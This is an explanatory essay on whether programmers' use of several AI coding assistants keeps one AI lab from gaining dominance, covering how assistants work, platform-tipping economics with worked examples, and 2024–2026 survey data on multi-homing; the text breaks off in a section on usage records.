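# Does the use of several AI coding assistants make control by one AI lab less likely?

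## Coding assistants, multi-homing and what single-firm control means

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes, edits and tests software with the help of a large AI model. Early assistants suggested how to finish a line of code, while current ones carry out a whole task from an instruction in ordinary language. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 15,000 professional programmers, 90% used an assistant at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% did so daily.

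A handful of AI labs (companies that train large AI models) produce the models used for most AI-assisted coding. Many programmers and employers buy from more than one lab and can switch between them. Whether this makes control by a single lab less likely depends on what "control" means. It also depends on which part of a coding assistant the customer is choosing, because the parts often come from different companies.

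### Inside a coding assistant

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, when a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the lab's assistant typically runs the project's tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

The model cannot do any of this alone, since it only takes in text and produces text. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, explains that a model works on tokens, fragments of text that it handles as whole numbers, and that providers charge by the number of tokens going in and coming out. A surrounding program, called a harness, turns the model into an assistant. It sends the model the programmer's request together with hidden instructions that list the available tools, such as a command line. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool,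 the harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle for OpenAI's assistant, Codex. The cycle repeats, possibly through hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool request. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, as distinct from training, which produces the model.

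The model doesn't retain the conversation between requests, so the harness stores it and resends it each time. Claude Code, for example, saves it in plain text files on the programmer's machine. In principle, a programmer can therefore hand a half-finished job to another lab's model, but there are some obstacles in practice. Codex conversations can include encrypted records of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI holds the decryption keys. Changing models midway also loses the discount that most providers give on text they have recently processed.

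### Who sells which part

Payments occur at several points between the lab and the programmer. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain for models that businesses use through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

A lab trains a model, and a provider runs it on large computer systems to answer requests. A lab can be its own provider and also sell through others. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anyone with the hardware can become a provider of an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters the lab has published. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 companies serving some of these models. An aggregator sells access to many labs' models through one connection. OpenRouter, the leading aggregator, carries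 hundreds of models and takes a fee of about 5%. It can choose among providers by price or speed, and it lets customers name a fallback model.

The harness is the part that programmers see and know by name. Anthropic writes in its documentation, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Anthropic makes both, but a harness and its model can come from different companies. Bolin notes that Codex users can connect the program to any service that accepts requests in the format Codex uses.

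As of late 2026, the best-known coding assistants have various owners. Anthropic makes Claude Code, OpenAI makes Codex and Google makes Antigravity. GitHub Copilot, the early market leader, belongs to Microsoft. OpenCode is an open-source project that doesn't carry a large company's name. JetBrains sells its own assistant and also lets customers run Codex, Copilot, OpenCode and a version of Anthropic's agent inside its code editors. There are also many smaller products. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026), a guide that includes the company's own product, covers 36 agents.

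Cursor's position has changed the most. It grew as an independent company that relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic while both labs competed with it, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets 60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. By the end of April 2026, its annualized revenue had reached $3 billion. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. SpaceX also owns xAI, the lab behind the Grok models, so Cursor now has a parent that trains large models and wants customers for them.

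### Multi-homing, switching costs and tipping

Multi-homing means using two or more competing suppliers in the same period, as a driver does by keeping two ride-hailing apps open and accepting the better fare. A driver who works through only one app is single-homing. The switching cost is whatever the driver would lose in money, time or quality by moving from one app to the other, such as a good rating built up over years or a bonus for completing a set number of trips.

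Ride-hailing also has a network effect, meaning the product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Passengers prefer the app with more drivers because the wait is shorter, and drivers prefer the app with more passengers. If everyone single-homes, a small lead can grow as the larger app attracts more drivers, who attract more passengers, until it has most of the market. Economists call this tipping. If drivers run both apps, a new driver on the larger app is probably available on the smaller one too, so the wait is about the same on either and the larger app's lead gives passengers less reason to abandon its rival.

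A customer of coding assistants can multi-home in one layer of the market and single-home in another. A programmer who uses both Claude Code and Codex spreads work over two labs. One who uses Claude Code and a Claude model inside Cursor uses two programs but only one lab. A company that buys Claude through both Amazon and Google has protected itself against an outage at either cloud, but it depends on Anthropic as much as before. Someone who runs OpenCode through OpenRouter may use five labs' models while relying on a single aggregator to reach them. A survey that counts the tools people use can therefore overstate or understate the number of labs they support.

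How a company divides its requests also matters. A company that sends 95% of its requests to one lab and 5% to another is multi-homing by the definition, though the second lab earns little from it. Multi-homing is also different from being able to switch suppliers. A company with a single supplier may be able to replace it in an afternoon, which gives the company bargaining power even though it doesn't multi-home. Another company may use two suppliers for different jobs and be unable to replace either with the other.

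### What a single firm might control

People who worry about one AI lab gaining control mean at least three different things by "control", and multi-homing affects each differently.

Single-firm control can mean market dominance, a share of sales large and lasting enough to let one firm set terms for everyone else. The usual complaints about monopolies apply, such as high prices and slow improvement. Duration matters as much as size, because a lab that leads for four months and then loses its customers to a better model has had little chance to dictate terms. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that labs can earn little in the long run from selling access to models that are nearly alike, so they will seek lasting power more through products that are harder to leave. Their most extreme case is an AI "digital worker" that every team in a company relies on and that gradually accumulates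 the company's unwritten knowledge. They write that such a worker "effectively cannot be fired" unless the customer can take that knowledge elsewhere.

A supplier can also hold power over particular customers without being dominant. Two weeks after the Cursor sale closed, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its contract to supply models to Cursor. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November 2026 and said it would provide no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it was ending the contract because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and it cited Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated them. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership.

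OpenAI did not lead the market for coding assistants when it moved to stop supplying models to Cursor. In JetBrains' survey, 16% of programmers used Codex at work, against 39% for Claude Code. OpenAI's leverage came from programmers who had grown used to its models inside Cursor. A cut-off of this kind hurts a customer less if it has other models to use, and Cursor was already shipping Grok 4.5, which it had developed with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

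The most serious fear is about capability, and sales matter to it only indirectly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote that definition in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and allow that the holder could be a state or a company. They have in mind an actor that uses very capable AI to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily.

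Complete world domination is hard to test for. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, offers a more workable standard, under which an actor must be able, on its own, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while continuing its own development, and must plausibly be willing to do so. Bostrom had treated the ability and the will to use it separately. The early Cold War shows why Pimpale combines them. The United States alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers argued for a preventive war. But the idea never went further than a strategy exercise, and the Soviet Union went on to build its own bombers and missiles.

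For AI labs, it is useful to define a decisive advantage somewhat more broadly than Bostrom does, as a lead in AI capability large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals, whatever the holder's share of sales. Some critics doubt that a lead in AI would give its holder that kind of power. Pimpale summarizes the main doubts: a new weapon may need energy, materials and physical experiments as well as intelligence, the victim may still be able to retaliate, and secrets leak. A private company would face a further difficulty, because capabilities that work as an open threat usually require a state's backing. A lab would therefore be more likely to depend on a capability that works only while it is secret.

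A lab could have one of these kinds of control without the others. It might dominate sales with models no better than its rivals' because customers find it too much trouble to switch. It might also hold a decisive advantage from a model it has never sold to anyone.

### The reassuring argument

Narayanan and Kapur find it odd that public discussion of AI worries about monopoly when users can switch easily and the leading models are close substitutes. At least three labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have kept up with the frontier, and Narayanan and Kapur expect it to stay competitive. Together with the habit of using several assistants, observations like these suggest a hopeful argument with four links, running from a programmer's choice of tools to the balance of power between labs.

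1. Programmers and companies spread their use over several labs.
2. That spreading stops the market from tipping to one lab.
3. A market that has not tipped keeps several labs funded well enough to go on training leading models.
4. Funded rivals prevent any one lab from gaining a decisive advantage.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Customers might pay for three subscriptions but do nearly all their work with one, so that their use isn't spread in a way that affects the labs' income. Or they might divide their work among several assistants, and the market could still tip toward the leader because it has an advantage unrelated to customers' habits, such as control of scarce computing hardware.

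An open market may not produce well-funded rivals. A standard result in economics, the Bertrand paradox, holds that when firms sell an identical product and compete on price, the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. Narayanan and Kapur think that inference comes unusually close to meeting these conditions, partly because switching costs are low. If they are right, the ease of switching that keeps any lab from capturing the market would also leave labs little money to train their next models. Several labs could then split the customers evenly without any of them earning enough to stay at the frontier.

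Funded rivals might also be too far behind to matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a lead of months could be decisive if AI progress suddenly accelerated, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. Narayanan and Kapur consider such a sudden acceleration highly implausible. Pimpale thinks a decisive advantage is less likely if AI takes months or years, instead of hours, to reach superhuman ability, because several labs may then be approaching it at the same time.

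If one link in the chain fails, the conclusion could still be true, because rivals could survive in a market that had tipped with money from investors, a parent company's other businesses or a government. The danger of a lab cutting off access hardly depends on the chain. Whether or not the market has tipped, a company is safer if it already has a second supplier in place when the first one withdraws. A company that has built everything around a single lab's model is exposed even if that lab has plenty of healthy competitors.

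## When markets tip to one firm, and how multi-homing changes that

The idea that customers can keep a market from tipping to one firm by using several firms' products comes from theory developed in the 1980s. Jullien, Pavan and Rysman (2021), in *Two-sided Markets, Pricing, and Network Effects*, name papers by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (1985) and by Brian Arthur (1989) among that theory's starting points.

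Katz and Shapiro studied buyers who care how large each firm's network will become. If these buyers all expect one firm to win, they can all join it and make it win. Arthur studied people who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Some people naturally prefer one technology and some the other, and at first they choose the one they prefer. But a chance run of people who prefer the same technology can put it so far ahead that even those who would have preferred its rival choose it. After that, nobody picks the rival, even though it may have been the better technology.

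In the standard version of Arthur's model, the benefit of choosing a product grows without limit as more people use it, so it eventually outweighs any difference in taste and the market tips to one product. If the benefit is limited, the market can stay divided.

### A model with two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell equally good assistants at the same price. Their users differ in taste and are spread evenly along what economists call a Hotelling line, which runs from A's most natural customers at 0 to B's at 1. A user at point x loses t·x in satisfaction by choosing A and t·(1 − x) by choosing B, so t measures how strongly people care about the difference between the products. Each user also benefits from others using the same firm, by a·s if that firm has a share s of all users.

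Users choose afresh every month after looking at last month's shares. If A had a share s, a user at x compares a·s − t·x with a·(1 − s) − t·(1 − x). The two are equal at

x = 1/2 + (a/t) × (s − 1/2).

Everyone to the left of that point picks A, so x is also A's new share. A's lead over an even split therefore changes by a factor of a/t each month. If a is smaller than t, the lead shrinks and the market drifts back to half and half, but if a is larger than t, the market tips and the lead grows until A has everyone.

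If a fraction m of users join both firms, they add the same number to each firm's user base and don't affect the difference between the two. Only the remaining 1 − m of users can make one user base larger than the other, so the multiplier falls to a(1 − m)/t.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 1.2, t = 1 and A starts with 55% of users. If nobody multi-homes, the multiplier is 1.2. A's lead above 50% grows from 5 points to 6, then 7.2, and A has the whole market after 13 months. If 30% of users join both firms and A starts with 55% of the single-homing users, A has 68.5% of all users and B has 61.5%. The gap between them is 7 points instead of 10. The multiplier is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so A's lead above 50% among single-homing users falls to 4.2 points in the first month and keeps shrinking. With these values of a and t, the market doesn't tip if more than one in six users multi-home.

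The result assumes that multi-homers are a fixed group with the same spread of tastes as everyone else, that switching is free, and that prices stay equal. In a real market, the follower could cut its price. In the example without multi-homing, B could hold its 45% by charging 0.02 less than A (in the same units as a and t), and could match A's share by charging 0.12 less.

The benefit of having other users also rises in a straight line with their number. *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (2025) notes that most theoretical work assumes this because it makes the mathematics manageable. The paper instead uses the logarithm of the number of users, so a firm's advantage depends on the ratio between its user numbers and its rival's. A firm with two million users then has the same advantage over a rival with one million as a firm with two thousand has over a rival with one thousand. If the benefit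 rose in a straight line, the first advantage would be a thousand times the second.

### When multi-homers have a favourite

So far a multi-homer counts fully for both firms. This makes sense if the benefit comes from being reachable, as on a telephone network. It makes less sense if the benefit comes from the volume of use, for instance because a firm improves its product by watching people work with it. In that case, a programmer who uses two assistants and gives one of them 90% of the work contributes nine times as much to that one as to the other.

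Suppose multi-homers choose their favourite supplier the way single-homing users choose their only one. Each multi-homer then adds 0.8 times as much to the gap in volume as a single-homing user, and the multiplier becomes a(1 − 0.2m)/t. With 30% of users multi-homing, the multiplier is 1.128, so the market still tips, but more slowly. The share of users who multi-home would have to exceed five in six to prevent tipping, up from one in six before.

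| Month | Nobody multi-homes | 30% multi-home and split their use evenly | 30% multi-home and give a favourite 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 54.2% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 62.4% | 52.1% | 59.1% |
| 10 | 81.0% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| 20 | 100% | 50.2% | 100% |

*Firm A's share of single-homing users in the illustration, with a = 1.2 and t = 1.*

Multi-homing can even make a market tip faster. If all the multi-homers favour the leading firm, A, its share of single-homing users rises from 55% to 68.6% in the first month, compared with 56% if nobody multi-homed.

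Multi-homing doesn't guarantee low fees in a more elaborate model either. In *Multihoming and oligopolistic platform competition*, Teh, Liu and colleagues model a market where every buyer and seller can join as many platforms as they like at no cost. If buyers have strong preferences about which platform to use for a purchase, fees are high because a seller who leaves a platform loses the business of buyers who prefer it, which gives the platform power over sellers. If buyers hardly care which platform they use, competition drives total fees down close to cost, even though people have joined the same number of platforms as in the first case.

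*An introduction to the economics of platform competition* (Belleflamme, 2020) cites a survey in which the average internet user had about four social media accounts in 2013 and about eight in 2017. That is heavy multi-homing, but these counts don't measure how people divided their time among the accounts.

### What the theory of two-sided markets adds

Most research on multi-homing concerns two-sided markets, in which a platform brings together two groups that want to deal with each other. For example, people who buy a games console want a wide choice of games, and studios prefer to make games for consoles that have many players. Players therefore benefit from other players, because a larger audience attracts more games. Jullien and colleagues call this feedback an indirect network effect.

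Tipping with two groups works much as it does in the one-group model, except that each group responds to the size of the other. In Belleflamme and Peitz's (2017) model in *Platform Competition*, a platform's lead among buyers draws in sellers, and the extra sellers draw in more buyers. Each side has a multiplier, which is the benefit it gets from the other side's presence divided by the strength of its members' tastes for one platform over another. The market tips if the product of the two multipliers is above 1. If sellers respond strongly, with a multiplier of 1.5, and buyers weakly, with 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the market stays divided.

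Belleflamme and Peitz mention tipping only in a footnote and then rule it out by assumption, so that both platforms survive. Bakos and Halaburda (2020), in *Platform Competition with Multi-Homing on Both Sides*, make the same assumption and describe it as typical of such models. Much of the literature therefore covers who pays and who profits in a market that already has two firms, but not whether one firm will take the whole market, which is the question that matters most here.

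Caillaud and Jullien (2003), in *Chicken & Egg*, address more directly whether a second firm can survive. They study intermediaries that match two groups, as a dating agency does, and that sometimes fail to find a match. When each person can use only one intermediary, a single firm dominates in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which nobody gains by changing their own choice. When people can multi-home by registering with two, the second registration gives them another chance of a match. Both firms can then have customers in equilibrium, but one firm may still dominate.

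Once several platforms exist, the effect of multi-homing on prices depends on who does it. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) explains this with payment cards. Suppose Visa lowers its charge to shops. If most American Express cardholders also carry a Visa card, a shop will be tempted to refuse the more expensive American Express card, because those customers can still pay with Visa. Multi-homing by cardholders therefore lets shops steer business toward the cheaper network, which makes the networks compete harder for shops.

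If cardholders carry only one card, a shop that wants their business must accept that card and pay what its network charges. *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Armstrong, 2005) analyses this as a "competing bottlenecks" model, which later work calls the competitive bottleneck. Platforms compete hard for the group that joins only one of them (the single-homing group), then act as monopolists when they sell the other group access to it. With coding assistants, the single-homing group would be programmers loyal to one product, and the buyers of access would be companies that make add-ons for it. If a programmer also uses a rival assistant, those companies can reach that programmer through either product.

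Belleflamme and Peitz find that multi-homers don't always pay higher fees. They compare a market in which everyone single-homes with one in which sellers may join both platforms. Allowing sellers to multi-home always raises fees for one side and lowers them for the other, but either side may be the one that pays more. In some cases buyers, sellers and platforms are all better off. When platforms gain by forcing sellers to choose one of them, buyers always lose, and sellers may lose as well.

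A platform can normally attract more of one group by charging the other group less, or even paying it to join. Bakos and Halaburda show that this reason for subsidies weakens or vanishes when some people on each side multi-home, meaning they use both platforms. If a driver already works on one ride-hailing app, recruiting that driver to a second adds little for passengers who have both apps. The result is strongest when everyone has joined at least one platform and meeting the same person on a second one brings no extra benefit.

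These models give some support to the idea that a divided market can keep several labs funded. In a numerical example, Bakos and Halaburda find that each platform's profit rises from 0.45 to 0.79 when one side gains the ability to multi-home. A customer who buys from both firms gives one of them an extra sale, and the firms no longer have to compete for that customer. *Endogenous Multihoming and Network Effects*, a model in which people buy a second product for its exclusive features, finds that stronger network effects can raise prices and profits if some consumers buy both, but that in some cases the firms would earn more if every consumer bought only one. We would therefore need data to tell whether multi-homing raises or lowers rival labs' profits.

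### When multi-homing helps the incumbent

*Platform Competition under Asymmetric Information* (Halaburda and Yehezkel, 2011) models an established platform and an entrant competing for a buyer and a seller, such as a phone user and a company that writes apps. The platforms offer the same technology. The incumbent's only advantage is that each side expects the other to join the incumbent, unless staying away from the entrant would be plainly foolish. Each side learns privately, and only after joining, what the new technology is worth to it.

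If the seller can join both platforms, it can try the entrant without giving anything up. But the buyer then expects to find the seller on the incumbent's platform anyway, so the buyer has less reason to move. The entrant has to offer the buyer a better deal, which reduces the entrant's profit. The incumbent can exploit this by keeping the buyer's fee low, or even paying the buyer to join, while leaving the seller with no surplus. When the buyer and the seller face roughly similar uncertainty, the incumbent keeps the market and earns more than it would if the seller had to choose one platform. When one side's uncertainty is much greater than the other's, multi-homing doesn't change the incumbent's profit.

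Exclusivity terms remove the incumbent's gain from multi-homing. If the incumbent made its preferred multi-homing offer, the entrant could win the market by requiring the seller to deal only with it. The incumbent anticipates this and instead makes the offer it would make if nobody could multi-home. It keeps the market but earns less profit, and the buyer and seller trade less than would be best for them jointly. If the buyer faces more uncertainty than the seller, the incumbent imposes exclusivity itself to stop the entrant from attracting both sides. Halaburda and Yehezkel conclude that competition authorities should take a restrictive view of such terms.

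The model's assumptions limit how far this applies to coding assistants. Buyers in the model can't multi-home, while programmers can. The platforms don't differ in taste or quality, so one of them must take the whole market, as in the two-firm model when t is zero. And if nobody has private information, both platforms earn nothing with or without multi-homing. Even so, the model is a counterexample to the claim that multi-homing always weakens an incumbent. The incumbent may not mind if the companies around its assistant also work with its rivals, as long as its customers stay.

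Firms can also discourage multi-homing without forbidding it. Bakos and Halaburda give the example of ride-hailing companies, which offer passengers loyalty rewards, sell them cheaper rides for an upfront fee, and finance drivers' vehicles on terms that limit work for other apps. A flat monthly subscription to a coding assistant is similar, because once a user has paid for it, extra use costs nothing up to the plan's limit.

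### Whether coding assistants have network effects

This matters for AI labs only if a, the benefit of other people's use, is large enough relative to t. A programmer working alone probably gets little direct benefit from other users. Claude Code fixes a failing test equally well whether a thousand other people use it or a million. More users can even make an assistant worse. Belleflamme notes that congestion on a platform with limited capacity is a negative network effect, and an assistant that slows down or limits use when demand is high is an example.

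Colleagues do benefit from using the same assistant, because they can share instruction files, habits and advice, and can review one another's work more easily. But this benefit is mostly limited to the company, since a programmer gains little from the tools that strangers at another firm use. Belleflamme observes that when people care only about users close to them, different platforms can establish themselves in different local markets. Each employer is a kind of local market here, so these network effects could push every company to settle on a single assistant while the industry as a whole stays divided among several.

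Indirect network effects could come through extensions, the add-ons that connect an assistant to a company's databases, issue trackers and other software. If each extension worked with only one assistant, developers would write for the most popular assistant first. The extra extensions would then attract more users to it, as a larger choice of games does for a console. Shared protocols weaken this effect. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools and data, in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. An extension that follows the protocol can work with several labs' assistants with little or no rewriting, so users of smaller assistants can benefit from extensions written for the most popular one.

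In the two-firm model, compatibility has the same effect as multi-homing. If a fraction c of the benefit carries over from one firm's users to the other's, the multiplier becomes a(1 − c)(1 − m)/t. With a = 1.2 and t = 1, a protocol that carries over half of the benefit lowers the multiplier to 0.6, even if nobody multi-homes.

However, Belleflamme points out that a platform can prevent interoperability more easily than it can prevent multi-homing, and that the platform with the larger network has the most to lose from competing on equal terms. A lab that pulled ahead might therefore lose interest in a shared standard, or add features that work only with its own products. Multi-homing could make this more likely. *Multihoming and compatibility* (Doğanoğlu and Wright, 2006) finds that firms gain less from compatibility when customers can get the benefits of both networks by paying for both.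 It also finds that multi-homing can be a poor substitute for compatibility, since customers pay twice and competition weakens.

Indirect network effects may be stronger among aggregators, such as OpenRouter, than among the labs. An aggregator is a two-sided platform, so having more customers gives providers more reason to connect, and having more providers makes it more useful to customers. The aggregator market could tip to one company without any lab gaining from it. But labs and independent hosts can sell through several channels at once, which leaves room for rival aggregators.

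*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that AI markets lack the feedback that built the largest web companies. It identifies three forces that helped search engines and social networks tip toward a single firm. Network effects drew users to where other users were. Data feedback loops let the leader improve its service by learning from its larger audience. And because the services were free, a newcomer couldn't attract people with a lower price.

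They find all three weak or missing in generative AI. They say most products, including coding assistance, serve individuals and don't connect users with one another. Conversations with a model are more complex than searches, so it is harder to use them to improve the model automatically, and training on text that other models have influenced can make a model worse. Running a model is also expensive, so labs charge for it, and a rival can compete on price as well as quality.

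The recent past fits their account. Google had looked like the clear leader in the decade before 2023, when OpenAI seemed to be building an uncatchable lead. By the autumn of 2024, many models had matched or passed GPT-4 on a widely used test of general knowledge. This shows that an early lead didn't last, but it is weaker evidence about network effects, because investors' money could have paid for rivals to catch up despite them.

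*Contested Ground* comes from Charles River Associates, a consultancy that advises companies on competition cases. Three of the paper's four main authors work there and have advised technology firms on AI, including Microsoft over its partnership with OpenAI. The fourth, Chiara Farronato of Harvard, has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic. The paper discloses these ties. Large AI companies benefit if regulators believe the market is in no danger of tipping, so the paper's judgments deserve more caution than its description of how the products work, which anyone can check.

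In its survey, about 80% of the 281 respondents who answered the question said their organization used more than one underlying model, and 38% said four or more. The respondents came from a Harvard institute's mailing list, and only 0.5% of those invited took part. People with an interest in AI were probably more likely to reply. The survey counted models used anywhere in an organization, for any purpose, and the paper gives no figures on how organizations divided their work among them.

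Asoni and colleagues accept that the market could become less open. They count about 85 companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, but only about 20 that design the chips and 5 that manufacture them. Firms with power over those inputs could still put pressure on the others. They also think network effects and data loops could appear if products come to depend on customers' own data or become part of larger platforms.

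If user-to-user effects are as weak as they seem, they are unlikely to tip the market for coding assistants, which leaves little tipping for multi-homing to prevent. But tipping in the model depends on the ratio of a to t, and t may be small too. If the leading models are close substitutes, as *Up the Stack* argues, few programmers will be strongly attached to one of them. With t at 0.1, a network benefit of only 0.12 would tip a market of single-homing users.

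A small t also makes market shares swing widely for reasons unrelated to how many other people use an assistant. With a at zero and t at 0.1, an assistant that is better by 0.1 wins every user who picks only one. That would look like tipping in a chart of market shares, but the lead wouldn't reinforce itself, and a rival's next model could reverse it.

Learning from use is a harder case, though Asoni and colleagues judged it to be modest in June 2025. A coding assistant runs tests and reads the results, so its sessions can record which changes worked, a clearer signal than most conversations give. If a lab can use these records to improve its models, the benefit depends on how much work customers send it. In that case, a customer who subscribes to two assistants but sends 90% of the work to one lab does little to limit that lab's advantage.

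## How much programmers and companies use more than one provider

It is hard to tell from published figures how many customers divide their work that unevenly. Surveys usually count the tools a person uses or the models a company runs. Few count the labs behind them, and even fewer measure how much work each lab gets.

### Tools, labs and shares of work

In 2024, programmers who used two AI tools often relied on one lab for both. Orosz (2026) recalls in *Deepdive* that the standard choice was a GitHub Copilot licence plus ChatGPT, and that respondents to a 2024 survey mentioned those two tools more often than all others combined. Copilot was a Microsoft product, but for most of that year it ran on models from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT.

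The same overlap occurs today when someone uses Claude Code alongside a Claude model in Cursor. Uvik Software's buying guide, *Claude Code vs Cursor vs Copilot vs Codex*, advises teams to combine the two programs if they need both large changes across many files and interactive editing. The programmer can still switch to another lab's model in seconds by changing a setting in Cursor.

Programmers can also use several labs through a single tool. IT Brew's *The most popular AI coding tools right now* describes an engineer who likes Copilot because it offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and because a small change to the code may not need the most powerful one. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) describes Air, an environment that can run agents from all three labs at the same time. A survey of tools would count Copilot or Air once, even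 if a programmer used it to work with several labs.

We can estimate how many labs a person effectively relies on by squaring each lab's share of their work, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. An even split between two labs gives 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. A 90%/10% split gives 1/(0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.22, so by this measure the second lab adds only about a fifth as much as it would with an even split.

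| Programmer's set-up | Tools | Labs | Largest lab's share | Effective number of labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, and Cursor set to a Claude model | 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Claude Code for 90% of work, Codex for 10% | 2 | 2 | 90% | 1.22 |
| Claude Code and Codex, half each | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.00 |
| Copilot only, with 60% Claude, 30% GPT and 10% Gemini models | 1 | 3 | 60% | 2.17 |

*Invented examples. The programmer with one tool spreads work the most.*

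### What the surveys count

Most respondents to The Pragmatic Engineer's survey *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) used between two and four AI tools. The survey received 906 responses from subscribers to an engineering newsletter. Most respondents lived in Europe or the United States, and the median respondent had 11 to 15 years' experience.

The same survey suggests that respondents relied much more heavily on one lab. The Pragmatic Engineer asked separately which models they "primarily" used for coding-related work. Respondents named Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's latest models when the survey began, more often than all other models combined. Because the question asked about primary use, people may have left out models they use only now and then, so the answers are better evidence of favourites than of every lab a person uses. About one respondent in eight used the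 default model their employer had chosen.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports a different result. More than 30,000 people took part, and Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly tied as model providers, with Google a distant third. Both surveys could be right if many programmers use both leading labs but do most of their coding with Anthropic's models. A question about all the models they use would then produce a near tie, while a question about their main models would produce a large lead for Anthropic. But the Stack Overflow results came out half a year later and cover a different group of people, and either could explain the difference.

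Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%) were the most popular coding agents in the Stack Overflow survey. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 25% of that group use both, because the percentages add up to 125%. This is firm evidence that many people use two tools, but weaker evidence that they use models from two labs, because Copilot users can choose Claude models.

JetBrains' surveys suggest that using several agents is less common among programmers in general than among newsletter readers. In its survey of May to July 2026, 90% of programmers used a coding agent at least weekly. At work, 39% used Claude Code, 21% Copilot, 16% Codex, 12% Cursor, 9% JetBrains' own tools, 7% OpenCode and 6% Google's Antigravity. These shares add up to about 110%, or roughly 1.2 listed products for each weekly user. The true average is higher, because the sum leaves out smaller products,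 but programmers would have to use many unlisted tools for it to reach the two to four that most newsletter readers reported.

Differences in how the surveys recruited people probably explain much of this gap. Subscribers to a newsletter about software engineering are likely to be more interested in new tools than the average programmer. JetBrains sells coding tools, but it advertised its January 2026 survey of more than 10,000 programmers mainly on Instagram, and in China on the platform Zhihu. The advertisements didn't mention AI and mostly didn't mention JetBrains. The company also set quotas by region and weighted the answers. Its figures are therefore more representative of programmers as a whole, though the newsletter's may better reflect those who adopt new tools first.

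The surveys also differ in whether they count chatbots. JetBrains found in January that 28% of programmers used the ChatGPT chatbot for coding at work, while only 3% used Codex. A survey that counted only coding agents would have missed most of the programmers using OpenAI's products. Adding the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chatbots to the specialized tools that JetBrains lists for January raises the total from about 85 to 128 uses per 100 programmers. Some of this added use involves a second lab, as when a programmer edits code with Claude Code and asks ChatGPT to explain an error message, but some stays with the same lab, as when that programmer asks Claude's chatbot instead.

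JetBrains comes closest to measuring how heavily programmers rely on one tool. In mid-2026, 39% of its respondents used Claude Code at work, and 31% named it as their most used coding tool. So roughly one in five Claude Code users used another tool more, and therefore used at least two. JetBrains doesn't publish how much of their work people do in each tool, so the other four-fifths could include people who use only Claude Code and people who do 55% of their work in it and 45% in Codex.

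Notion, Amplify and Vercel's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* has the highest figure for use of more than one model, at 81% of those who answered the question. The three companies (a maker of workplace software, a venture capital firm and a web-hosting company) collected 1,053 responses between 16 May and 15 June 2026. Founders and chief technology officers made up 23% of the respondents and AI engineers another 19%, so this group is even more involved in AI than the newsletter's readers. Many were also choosing models to build into their own products, which is a different decision from choosing a coding assistant.

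The 81% includes people who switch between a large and a small model from the same lab, so it doesn't show how many use more than one lab. In the same survey, 54% of respondents used open-weight models, and more than 90% of those people also used closed ones, whose parameters the lab keeps private. Nearly half of the respondents therefore used both kinds. Most of them probably used models from at least two labs, although a few labs, including OpenAI and Google, publish some models and keep others closed.

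The number of companies that use several providers does not show how many programmers do. If half of a company's programmers use only Claude Code and the other half use only Codex, the company divides its work evenly between two labs, although no programmer uses both. An employer may also pay for tools that its staff rarely open. LeadDev's *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (2026) puts adoption of Claude Code at 78% but daily use at 50%. One engineering leader blamed procurement, saying that engineers were going around the approved tools to find something better. A company's list of licences may therefore include suppliers that get little work and leave out others that its programmers have found for themselves.

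### What usage records show

Usage records don't rely on people to remember and report accurately what they use. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected public data from the aggregator OpenRouter for January to April 2025. The data included two popular coding assistants, Cline and Roo Code, which let users choose a model. In the week before 11 April, Cline users consumed about 315 billion tokens through OpenRouter, and Roo Code users consumed about 232 billion.

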